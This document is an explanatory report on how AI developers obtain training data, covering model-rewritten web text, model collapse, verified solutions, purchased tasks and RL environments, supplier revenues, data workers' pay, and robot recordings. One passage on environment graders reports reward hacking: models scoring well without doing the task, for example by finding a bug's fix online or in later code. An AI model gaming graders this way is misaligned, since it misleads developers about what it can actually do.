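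## Text written by models

A developer can have a language model rewrite a page with a low quality score instead of discarding it. Developers can also ask a model to write text without a source page, or to solve problems whose solutions a program can check. All of this is synthetic data, but its information comes from different sources. A rewritten page takes its content mostly from the original, while freely generated text takes it from what the model learned in training. A checked solution also gains information from the check.

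### Rewriting web pages

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, describes how Nvidia produced the highest-quality part of its Nemotron-CC data set. A classifier picked out high-quality web pages, and a language model then rewrote each page following a variety of instructions. This produced 1.5 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the text that DeepSeek used for its largest V4 model.

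Typical instructions ask for clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or for a question-and-answer conversation. In one example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) start with a sentence about the Delphi method, a forecasting technique that the American military developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Their model rewrote the sentence as a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer. The model in training gets the same facts in a new form.

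Rewriting needs little computation. By the bookkeeping rule, a model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion operations for each token it writes. Writing 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 5 × 10^22 including the work of reading the source pages. A training run of 10^26 operations uses 2,000 times as much. (Chips usually run less efficiently when writing text than when training, so the real gap is smaller.)

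DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rewriting heavily or benefiting from it. It does not give the share of rewritten text in any of these models' training data, so the best figures for a named model are still the 2024 figures for Microsoft's Phi-4.

### Phi-4 and generated lessons

Microsoft trains its small Phi models largely on text written by larger models. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Microsoft chose 20,000 topics for phi-1.5 and had a model write roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material about them. The only human-written text in the training set was 6 billion tokens of code.

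Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, used far more synthetic text and tied it more closely to sources. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe 50 kinds of synthetic data set, most of which they built in roughly this way:

1. Software picks passages from web pages, books and code, and scores each for its facts and reasoning.
2. A model turns the passage into an exercise, a discussion or a reasoning task.
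3. A model criticises the result and revises it.
4. Where a test is possible, such as running a program, the developers discard what fails.

They trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens.

| Kind of text | Distinct tokens | Passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 1,300 billion | 1.2 | 15% |
| Rewritten web pages | 290 billion | 5.2 | 15% |
| Other synthetic text | 290 billion | 13.8 | 40% |
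| Code, partly synthetic | 820 billion | 2.4 | 20% |
| Books, papers and similar sources | 580 billion | 1.7 | 10% |

People often describe Phi-4's training data as 40% synthetic, but that leaves out the rewritten pages. With them the share is 55%, plus an unknown part of the code. Counting each text only once, the share is about 18%, because Microsoft repeated the synthetic text so often. (Elsewhere in the report, Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic text at about 400 billion tokens, which does not match the table's 580 billion.)

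Nearly 14 passes should cause less overfitting than one might expect, because z, the measure of how much repetition harms a model, is only about 0.6 here, the same as for four passes at Chinchilla's ratio. In a smaller experiment, 12 passes over the synthetic text gave better results than four passes plus new web pages.

Abdin and colleagues also trained a model of 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone. Compared with Microsoft's previous model, it gained 12 points on a programming test but lost 15 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA loss was 8 points. A short lesson on mechanics teaches a method well but leaves out most of the obscure facts scattered across the web, so the final mixture still included web pages.

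### How rare things disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), found that repeatedly and indiscriminately training models on other models' output causes irreversible defects, because the rare parts of the original data vanish. They called this model collapse and observed it in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

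Random sampling alone can make rare facts disappear when models train on text written by other models. For example, a collection of 1,000 sentences might state 90 common facts ten times each and 100 rare facts once each. If a model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences by choosing facts at random in the same proportions, the chance that it never states a particular rare fact is 0.999^1000, or 37%. A second model trained only on the new sentences cannot learn the facts they omit, and it will leave out others when it writes its own.

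| Rounds of writing | Rare facts left, of 100 | Common facts left, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 90 |
| 2 | 47 | 90 |
| 5 | 27 | 86 |
| 10 | 16 | 74 |

Each collection still has 1,000 sentences, so the surviving facts appear more and more often. Real models generalise and do not lose facts this neatly, but developers often make them favour their most likely words when they write, which speeds up the loss.

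The example depends on discarding the original sentences. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that data normally accumulates. They trained sequences of language models from scratch and confirmed that replacing real text with each generation's output led towards collapse, but the models did not collapse when they kept the real text and added each generation's output to it. *Collapse or Thrive* reports further experiments on statistical models and language-model fine-tuning that confirm collapse can be contained.

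The reason is simple to calculate. A model's estimate of how common a fact is has some sampling error, with a variance of v for a model trained on the original collection. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, every generation adds about another v, so the tenth has a variance of about 10v. If the developer keeps everything, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the collection, so its error adds only a hundredth of v. The total is

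v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 v

The error therefore never rises by more than about 64%, even as the share of real text falls towards zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this sum.

By the same sum, ten batches of real text would have cut the variance to a tenth of v, while one real batch and nine synthetic ones raised it to about 1.55v. Adding unselected model output to the original text avoids a disaster, but the model would have done better with the original text alone.

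### What the two sides assume

This difference in standards explains much of the dispute, and both results can be true. Gerstgrasser's group studied whether the error keeps growing. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares the model with one trained on real data and proves, for simplified models, that some damage generally remains unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The paper also finds that when synthetic data differs greatly from real data, the damage is generally greater for larger models, though the pattern can reverse for models large enough to fit their training data exactly.

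King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a result in *Physical Review Letters* that uses the weaker standard. For a family of simple statistical models, a single real data point in the training set prevents collapse, no matter how much synthetic data the set contains. One data point cannot make a model accurate, and the team has not yet tested the idea on large neural networks.

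The studies also differ in how they treat synthetic text before training. The warnings mostly concern text that nobody has selected or corrected, while several proposed remedies select text using the model's own confidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, and that a model can prevent this by filtering its outputs by confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), however, cites a proof that selection can speed up collapse if it favours a biased sample.

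According to Parker's *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026), a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* uses confidence differently. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues observed that models are more confident about text they have generated than about text they have never seen. They therefore changed the training loss to ignore any token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a token with a probability of 0.95 would have no effect on training.

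This let models tolerate about 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. It is useful because developers don't have to know which pages a machine wrote, and detectors often misidentify them. But it only delays collapse.

Some of the damage may also be easy to repair. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* tested a similar method, which gives less weight to confident predictions, and found that it left a self-trained model underconfident. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that controls how widely the model spreads its probabilities, largely corrected this.

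For developers, the assumption about keeping real text matters most. They have crawls from before ChatGPT and no reason to delete them, so training only on the previous model's output is unrealistic. They are also unlikely to add synthetic text without selecting it. The more practical question is whether mixing carefully made synthetic text with real text produces a better model.

### Rewritten text against real text

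Four groups besides Microsoft have tested this by training otherwise similar models on different mixtures. DatologyAI did so in *BeyondWeb*. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, returned to the unlimited-compute setting of their earlier work. Yu and Xiong studied models trained on a tenth of the text that Chinchilla's rule recommends.

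| Study | Largest model | Real text | Model-written text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | two-thirds of the mixture | one-third, rewritten | same loss as web text alone, 5 to 10 times faster |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 60% | 40%, rewritten | same scores as web text alone, with 7.7 times fewer tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.3 billion | 0.2 billion tokens, repeated | up to 32 versions of each page | like having 1.48 to 1.80 times as much real text |
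| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | up to 4 billion tokens, repeated | new versions during training | 3.4 to 5.2 times the effective text of repetition alone |

The speed-ups in the first two rows come partly from cleaning. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered Common Crawl text, and DatologyAI used a collection with very little filtering. A developer who already filters well would gain less.

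DatologyAI also ran a fairer comparison, with 10 billion tokens of good web text. A model trained on this text twice averaged 45.5% on 14 tests, while one trained on it once, along with a rewritten version, averaged 49.2%. A model trained once on 20 billion tokens of real text averaged 46.2%, so on these tests rewriting the same pages helped more than doubling the number of pages. Such tests use a question-and-answer format, which is rare on the web and common in rewritten text.

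Kim and colleagues gave rewriting a harder test by measuring how well the trained model predicted ordinary web pages. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 pages as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, and more versions would probably not have lowered it much further. At about 700 tokens per version, the rewriting produced 3.7 billion tokens. These helped as much as about 96 million extra tokens of real text, so one real token was worth almost 40 rewritten ones.

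Joining all the versions of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, made better use of the same pages and was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much real text. The best method split each page into parts and had Llama write a short explanation of how each part led to the next. It produced only about 2.2 billion tokens of new text and was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much real text.

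Yu and Xiong's system, SynPro, adapts the rewriting to the model being trained. The model first trains on the real pages and one set of rewrites until it stops improving. The researchers then retrain the rewriter, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and text that the model has not yet learned. They add the new rewrites to the training set and repeat the cycle about three times. For models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, this method beat training on the same amount of entirely new web text.

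Gains of this size would delay the date when text runs out, but not by much. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, Kim and colleagues' result would give a developer five to eight months on top of what repetition provides, and Yu and Xiong's would give 17 to 23 months. The results probably differ largely because Yu and Xiong used nine question-answering tests rather than the loss on web pages.

### How much to mix in, and who should write it

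Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks that a model wrote from keywords did clearly worse than web text when used alone, but they helped when mixed in small amounts, often under 5% for small models. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) may help explain such limits. It finds that models trained on mixtures improve in three phases, which it links to learning common and rare knowledge.

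Using a larger model to rewrite text does not help much. Rewrites by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced better results than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and sometimes worse. DatologyAI also found only small gains above 3 billion parameters. Developers can therefore keep rewriting costs low by using small models, but they cannot expect better synthetic text just because their best models improve.

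Larger models may benefit less from synthetic text. When Kang and colleagues kept the amount of training text at 50 billion tokens, larger models were less tolerant of a high synthetic share and gained less from added textbooks. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and they caution that these trends need to be checked on models above 100 billion.

### Has synthetic text replaced real text?

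Stanford HAI concluded in its 2026 report that synthetic data "is still not replacing real data in pre-training". It said that mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training five- to tenfold but does not produce a better final model than real data does. It also found that purely synthetic training had worked only for smaller models and narrow tasks.

SynthLLM, cited as an example of a purely synthetic model, does not settle whether data-set creation can keep pace with larger models. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), which introduced it, shows that performance improves predictably as the synthetic set grows, but leaves pre-training to future work. SynthLLM turns ordinary pre-training text into questions and answers for fine-tuning a model that has already learned from real text.

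The claim that mixtures cannot surpass real data now looks too strong for small models. Kang and colleagues projected that most mixtures would reach a lower loss than Common Crawl alone, even with unlimited text and parameters. Their projection was an extrapolation, but SynPro's later results are direct measurements.

These experiments still do not show that models can do without human text, because the rewriter had always trained on far more text than its student. Llama 3.1 8B comes from a family that trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as a student limited to 0.2 billion real tokens. DatologyAI saw this effect when it had Llama simply continue half-paragraphs from 10 billion tokens of web text. Adding the continuations raised scores as much as adding 10 billion new real tokens, and DatologyAI acknowledged that the model may have been adding knowledge of its own.

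A developer that has already used all the good public text has no model trained on more text to do the rewriting. Kim and colleagues argue that their gains do not come only from the rewriter's extra knowledge, partly because other studies have found that models can improve by training on text they rewrote themselves. Yu and Xiong reward the rewriter for adding nothing to the source. Both responses are reasonable, but a proper test would train the rewriter and the student model on the same text, which Kim and colleagues considered too expensive at a useful scale.

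So Stanford HAI's main conclusion still holds. Rewriting lets a model learn more from each human-written page, which helps when those pages are scarce, and the largest developers appear to use it. But no published experiment has replaced the human-written pages in a large general model's training data without a loss of knowledge.

### Solutions that a program can check

Mathematics and code are different because a developer can often check whether a generated answer is right. If a model solves a type of problem one time in five, its unfiltered output is poor training material because most of the solutions are wrong. But if it tries a problem 16 times, it has a 97% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and a checker can discard the wrong ones. The next model then trains only on correct solutions, which are better than what its predecessor normally writes.

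Abdin and colleagues checked several kinds of data for Phi-4. To make programming exercises, they took existing code and had a model write an instruction that might have led to it. They kept the pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original. They also tested synthetic code by running it.

For questions collected from websites, they had a model answer each several times. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if none did. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct and used it to select solutions. This is a weaker check than running a program, because the vote confirms any mistake the model makes consistently, as with ImageNet's wild animals.

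The results suggest which abilities can grow this way. Much of the synthetic text used to train Phi-4 came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call Phi-4's teacher.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0% | 39.4% |

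The student model beat its teacher on mathematics and science. It also did well on American mathematics competitions held after Microsoft had finished collecting its data, so it had not just memorised the answers. It did very poorly on obscure facts, partly because a model with 14 billion parameters cannot store as many facts as a much larger one. Size does not fully explain the result, however, because its predecessor was the same size and did better, scoring 7.6%.

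Synthetic text can therefore contain information from the source page, information the writing model had already learned, and the results of checks. Rewording the first two kinds can make them much easier to learn, for example by putting a solution's reasoning before its answer. Abdin and colleagues found this to be one of the main advantages of synthetic text over human writing. But rewording cannot add missing facts, such as who won last week's election or the name of a village that appears only on one web page that nobody kept.

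A checker adds new information because it rejects answers that the model rated as plausible. A program that accepts one answer in five provides about 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 5) each time it accepts one. That is tiny compared with the length of a solution, but the model could not have supplied it. The information is only as good as the test, since a weak test can accept a wrong solution. A developer who wants more checked solutions also needs a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, with answers or tests that can be trusted.

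## Tasks and judgements made by paid people

Developers pay people to write many of these problems and their tests. Pre-training can use material that people have already published, but post-training needs material made for the purpose, mostly example answers, comparisons, grading guides and reinforcement-learning environments.

A person writes an example answer to show how a good assistant should reply, and the model learns to predict it token by token, as it did with web pages. The model can also supply examples itself. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that sell environments for an Epoch AI newsletter. They describe developers training models on a model's own successful attempts at a task, sometimes after a person has checked them.

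Comparisons are quicker to make. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its scores to reward the language model for answers people would probably prefer. Each choice supplies at most one bit of information, so the method needs many choices. It also rewards wrong answers that look right to the person judging.

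Developers buy grading guides, usually called rubrics, for work that most people cannot judge. A doctor might write one for a question about chest pain, listing what a good answer must mention and what advice would be dangerous. Another model then marks each answer against the list. The developer can use one guide to grade thousands of answers.

### Inside one environment

In a reinforcement-learning environment, the model has to carry out a task instead of just answering a question. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Airbnb, the website where people rent out homes. It has four parts:

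- The task is a written instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates.
- The tools are the actions open to the model, in this case clicking on parts of the page and typing into its fields.
- The starting state is the simulated site, with its listings, prices and filters, as the model finds it at the beginning of each attempt.
- The grader is a program that checks whether the model's final answer is right.

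The model tries the task many times from the same starting state. The training algorithm compares the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make the successful strategies more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64) and 92% in 128.

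Tasks can also become too easy. One suggestion was to drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Unlike good web pages, which remain useful for training later models, tasks lose their value as models improve, so developers have to keep buying harder ones.

The grader is often the hardest part to get right. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task asks, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. For example, a model that should be fixing a bug might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code stored in the same repository. Builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

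### What an environment costs

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes companies that hire overseas developers to copy sites such as the food-delivery service DoorDash. These companies often charge about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even a thousand at that price would cost only $20 million. Close copies of complicated products cost much more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the office messaging service Slack.

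Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and very complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. Since one copied site can support hundreds of tasks, the tasks together often cost more than the site. At the usual prices, 300 tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000, which is 3 to 30 times the price of a simple copy.

Companies say less about how long the work takes. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models and bought Deeptune in 2026. Two hundred applications in two years would be about two a week, but Foody does not give the team's size, so the time needed for one application could be anything from days to months.

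More money does not easily buy more good tasks. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard". Managers must check that contractors are not using a chatbot to write the tasks. They may also need a second person to solve a difficult task without seeing the answer, because a task that the model always fails might be impossible.

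### Ten million typists

Developers do not pay people to write text for pre-training because it would cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million typists would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars. Even that total is generous, because they assume 365 working days. With 250, it falls to 48 trillion words. They also assume that people can write good prose at 40 words a minute for eight hours, but that is a typing speed, and few people can think of things to say that fast.

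At that speed, an hour's work produces 2,400 words, or about 3,000 tokens. Producing the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's largest training run would take 11 billion hours and cost $110 billion at ten dollars an hour. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on all its model training in 2026.

Expert work can be useful in much smaller amounts because in reinforcement learning the model writes the text that it learns from. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much a model would soon write for each task:

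500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = 160 million tokens

A typist would need 53,000 hours, or 27 working years, to produce that much. This comparison overstates the task, because the model already contained most of the information in what it wrote. The new information is only 320 scores, one per attempt, but they show which attempts worked, which the model could not reliably determine itself.

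Small amounts can also be enough when a model learns from example answers, as Olmo 3 did from 200 worked examples repeated many times.

Erdil and colleagues also used their estimate to argue that laboratories should pay more for each task. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, 64 attempts cost $480, and five training runs bring the total to $2,400. They reasoned that nobody should spend $2,400 of computing on a task that cost $100 to make, because a bad task wastes all of that computing.

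There are reasons to discount the exact figure. It was a forecast for 2026, and when it was made, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives roughly $500 over five runs. The price includes xAI's profit, although Erdil and colleagues count this as a real cost because a laboratory could sell the computing instead. Their company, Mechanize, also sells expensive tasks. Their argument is a sound reason to avoid bad tasks, but it does not show that expensive tasks are good.

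### A $7 billion market

In July 2026 Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimated that AI companies were paying outside data suppliers roughly $7 billion a year. He expects them to spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030. The growth this requires is

(100 ÷ 7)^(1/4) ≈ 1.9 times a year

Depue argues that the internet was a one-time windfall for AI developers, who are running short of both public text and hard tasks with answers that a computer can check. Much of what models still lack is knowledge that people never wrote down or that companies keep to themselves. He also expects additional data to become more valuable as models improve. Improving a model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it would let a company fully automate that job, so even a small improvement might justify an expensive data set.

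Depue previously worked on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, so he knows this market from the buyer's side. He also recommends data companies as an investment without disclosing whether he owns shares in any. He gives no source for the $7 billion figure.

The suppliers' reported revenues are a useful check.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | $1.4 billion | – |
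| Scale AI | $870 million | – | – |
| Mercor | – | about $360 million | $614 million by the end of June |

The 2024 figures come from TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025), and Surge's 2025 revenue comes from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026). Mercor's figures come from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which reports that Mercor brought in 70% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

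Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that Mercor's sales reached a rate of $2 billion a year in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October. On that path, Mercor would take in about $1.9 billion in 2026. If Surge grows by 40% again, it will take in about $2 billion. That leaves about $3 billion of Depue's $7 billion total for Scale, for other large suppliers such as Turing and Handshake, and for the more than 35 companies that SemiAnalysis found selling environments. The total is plausible, though about $5 billion of it would have to come from companies with no reported 2026 revenue.

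*Feeding the machine*, an article apparently from 2025, cites a higher estimate from investors and industry insiders, who put the laboratories' data spending at over $10 billion that year. They may have been counting the laboratories' own data teams, which Depue leaves out.

The past growth rate looks compatible with his forecast, but only as an upper limit. Surge and Scale together took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, and going from there to $7 billion in 2026 also means growth of 1.9 times a year. Other suppliers had revenue in 2024 too, so the real rate was lower. Surge grew by at most 40% in 2025. Mercor grew much faster, but it was partly filling the gap that Scale left when customers moved away from it. (Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in 2025.)

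A few customers could also change these numbers quickly. Makers of large general models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security incident in March. Laboratories are doing more of the work themselves, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans secret. That would reduce suppliers' revenue but not the demand for data.

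Depue's forecast also assumes that the owners of private knowledge will sell it. A reader commented on the essay that owners have good reason not to, since the model could then offer their expertise to their competitors. The reader proposed that laboratories instead build models that learn on the customer's premises and send nothing back to their maker. Depue accepts that models might come to need less data, but thinks such progress is too unpredictable to plan on.

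### Data spending and compute spending

Data is still much cheaper than computing. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, according to a report that Barber and Denain cite. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, so the company's computing bill is about $18 billion a year. The environments would cost about 6% as much. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic's data budget, because the $1 billion was a plan and excludes other kinds of data, and the computing bill includes the cost of serving customers.

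These figures also support Erdil and colleagues' point about cheap tasks. If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 of them, and training on them at $2,400 each would cost $1.2 billion in computing. At $200 each, it would get five million tasks, and training on them would cost $12 billion, two-thirds of its computing bill. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing can train on only a limited number of tasks, so it has a reason to pay for better ones.

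Data spending was a larger fraction of compute spending in 2024 than in 2026, though the only available figures compare a whole industry's data spending with one company's compute spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, while Surge and Scale took in $1.9 billion from all their customers. For 2026, Depue's $7 billion is 22% of OpenAI's planned $32 billion. Barber and Denain give $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing, which may cover less. The real share is lower in both years, because other laboratories also bought data from these suppliers and paid for their own computing.

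Depue expects laboratories to take spending on data as seriously as spending on computing. OpenAI expects to spend about $65 billion on training in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, the remaining three years average $114 billion, 3.6 times the 2026 figure. Depue forecasts that data spending will grow 14-fold over the same period. Unless other laboratories expand much faster than OpenAI, data's share of training spending would have to roughly quadruple. That could happen if expert tasks replace free text as the main way to improve models, but the market's growth so far doesn't imply that it will.

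### Can software write the tasks?

If software could make good environments, developers could spend far less than $100 billion on people. Code is the easiest case because a repository stores its history, including old bugs, the changes that fixed them and the tests that confirmed the fixes. A program can give the model the version from before a fix, then run the tests on the result. Setting this up is cheap enough that builders often make a new environment for every coding task, whereas they reuse one copy of a website for hundreds of tasks.

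Software can also create the bugs. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Princeton released SWE-smith, a system that plants bugs in working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail. It turned 128 repositories into about 50,000 tasks, which anyone can download. Buying that many tasks from experts at $200 each would cost $10 million. An open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on solutions to some of the SWE-smith tasks, solved 40% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

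Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would move away from generated tasks within about a year, because such tasks are less varied than handmade ones and their graders are less informative. They offered no experiment comparing the two. Depue's remark that experts already supply a large fraction of the hard tasks is consistent with the prediction, but it does not show how many tasks laboratories still generate.

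Automatic tests can also fail as graders. People had screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI said in February 2026 that the set had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Passing the tests is also a low standard. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass, although some are much better designed than others.

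Office tasks are harder to create automatically, and interviewees expected them to be one of the main areas of growth. There is no archive of correctly filed expense reports with a test for each, so somebody has to rebuild the software, invent realistic records and decide what counts as a correct result. Developers use AI to write copies of websites, but one laboratory researcher complained that these are usually too buggy to be useful and that many environments are bad as a result.

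The most promising approach is probably a version of the labelling loop in which a model drafts tasks for an environment that people have built, and experts correct them. This would save the experts time, but they would still have to check that each task was possible and that the model could not cheat.

### How much is open?

Barber and Denain describe the market as largely closed. A laboratory pays about four to five times as much for an exclusive task as for a shared one. The insiders in *Feeding the machine* said that the vast majority of the spending came from about five companies. With so few large buyers, a seller can earn about as much from one exclusive sale as from selling the same task to everyone, and would earn nothing by publishing it.

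The best-known attempt at an open collection is the Environments Hub, which the company Prime Intellect launched in August 2025. Prime Intellect also offers bounties for new environments. Some turn existing benchmarks or textbook questions into tasks, and others cover AI research. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) reports that a serious reinforcement-learning run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a university group can download tasks for free but may not be able to afford to train on them.

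### Who does the work

The best data on workers' conditions comes from Wilson and colleagues' December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. Most (120) labelled data, and half moderated content. The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, reported by 42 people, compared with average earnings in Kenya of about $540. Roughly half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone with that pay and those hours would earn between about 77 cents and $1.73 an hour.

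Two-thirds of the workers (89) had seen graphic material in their work, and 60 saw it every day. They earned no more than the others, even after Wilson and colleagues took hours and experience into account. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, and 79 for at least one large technology company. Of those 79, half saw graphic material daily, compared with about a third of the rest. The workers were not asked which job involved the material, so the difference does not show that working for a large company increases exposure.

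Wilson and colleagues sent the questionnaire to a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, and respondents volunteered and were not paid, so the sample was not random. People who join such a group may have worse jobs than other data workers, or may just be better informed about their jobs. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist, but it cannot show how common they are in Kenya, let alone elsewhere.

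Experts are at the other end of the market. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates, and 茄子 reports that they receive about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Divided among five million people, $410 million is $82 each, so most of them must have done little or no paid work in those six months.

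The revenue figures do not include an hourly rate, so the estimates here use a guess of $100 an hour. If two-thirds of a task's price goes to the person who writes it, a $200 task pays for 80 minutes of work and a $2,000 task for about 13 hours. The same share of Depue's $7 billion is $4.7 billion a year, enough to employ 23,000 experts full-time at $100 an hour, or 1.6 million people at the $250 a month typical of the Kenyan survey. The size of the workforce therefore depends almost entirely on how suppliers divide the money between experts and lower-paid workers.

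## Robot recordings: building a data set with no web to copy

Developers of language models pay for tasks and judgements only after training the model on trillions of tokens that people wrote for other reasons. Robots have no comparable supply of existing data. The web has plenty of towel-folding videos, but they do not record how a robot's motors should move, so people have had to create almost all robot data deliberately.

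### What one recording holds

Most robot models of this kind take in camera images and a written instruction, and output a movement. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a common format in which each example pairs recent images and an instruction with an action made of seven numbers. Three numbers move the robot's hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper. A complete attempt at a task, called a trajectory, is a long series of examples. At 15 actions a second, an hour of recording holds 54,000 examples, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

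The standard way to make these recordings is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares it to puppetry, except that a computer logs the position of every motor while cameras film the scene (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, 2025).

Recording demonstrations by teleoperation is slow because operators usually cannot feel what the robot touches, the controls lag and the view is poor. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 by steering a robot.

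A robot that recorded for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would produce 2,000 hours, so five robots would need a year to record 10,000 hours. Real output is lower because some recordings are useless. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a clean-up of DROID, an open set of robot-arm recordings, that removed failed attempts, recordings of motionless robots and recordings with missing labels. The clean-up kept 230 hours, about two-thirds of the total. Collectors report hours far more readily than costs, but each teleoperated hour costs at least an operator's wage and a share of the robot's price.

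### Pooling what laboratories had

In 2023 O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 existing data sets from 34 laboratories into Open X-Embodiment, an open collection of more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. They kept one camera view per data set and did not align the coordinate systems, so the same seven-number command could produce very different movements on two robots. Models trained on the mixture could still beat models trained only on data from the robot being tested.

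Pooling gathers recordings that already exist, so it works only once, and later growth needed new recordings. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 hours in DROID and 2,404 in AgiBot World, an open set made mostly with humanoid robots. Private sets are larger. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) puts the training set for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, at over 10,000 hours, and *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes training on 20,000 hours.

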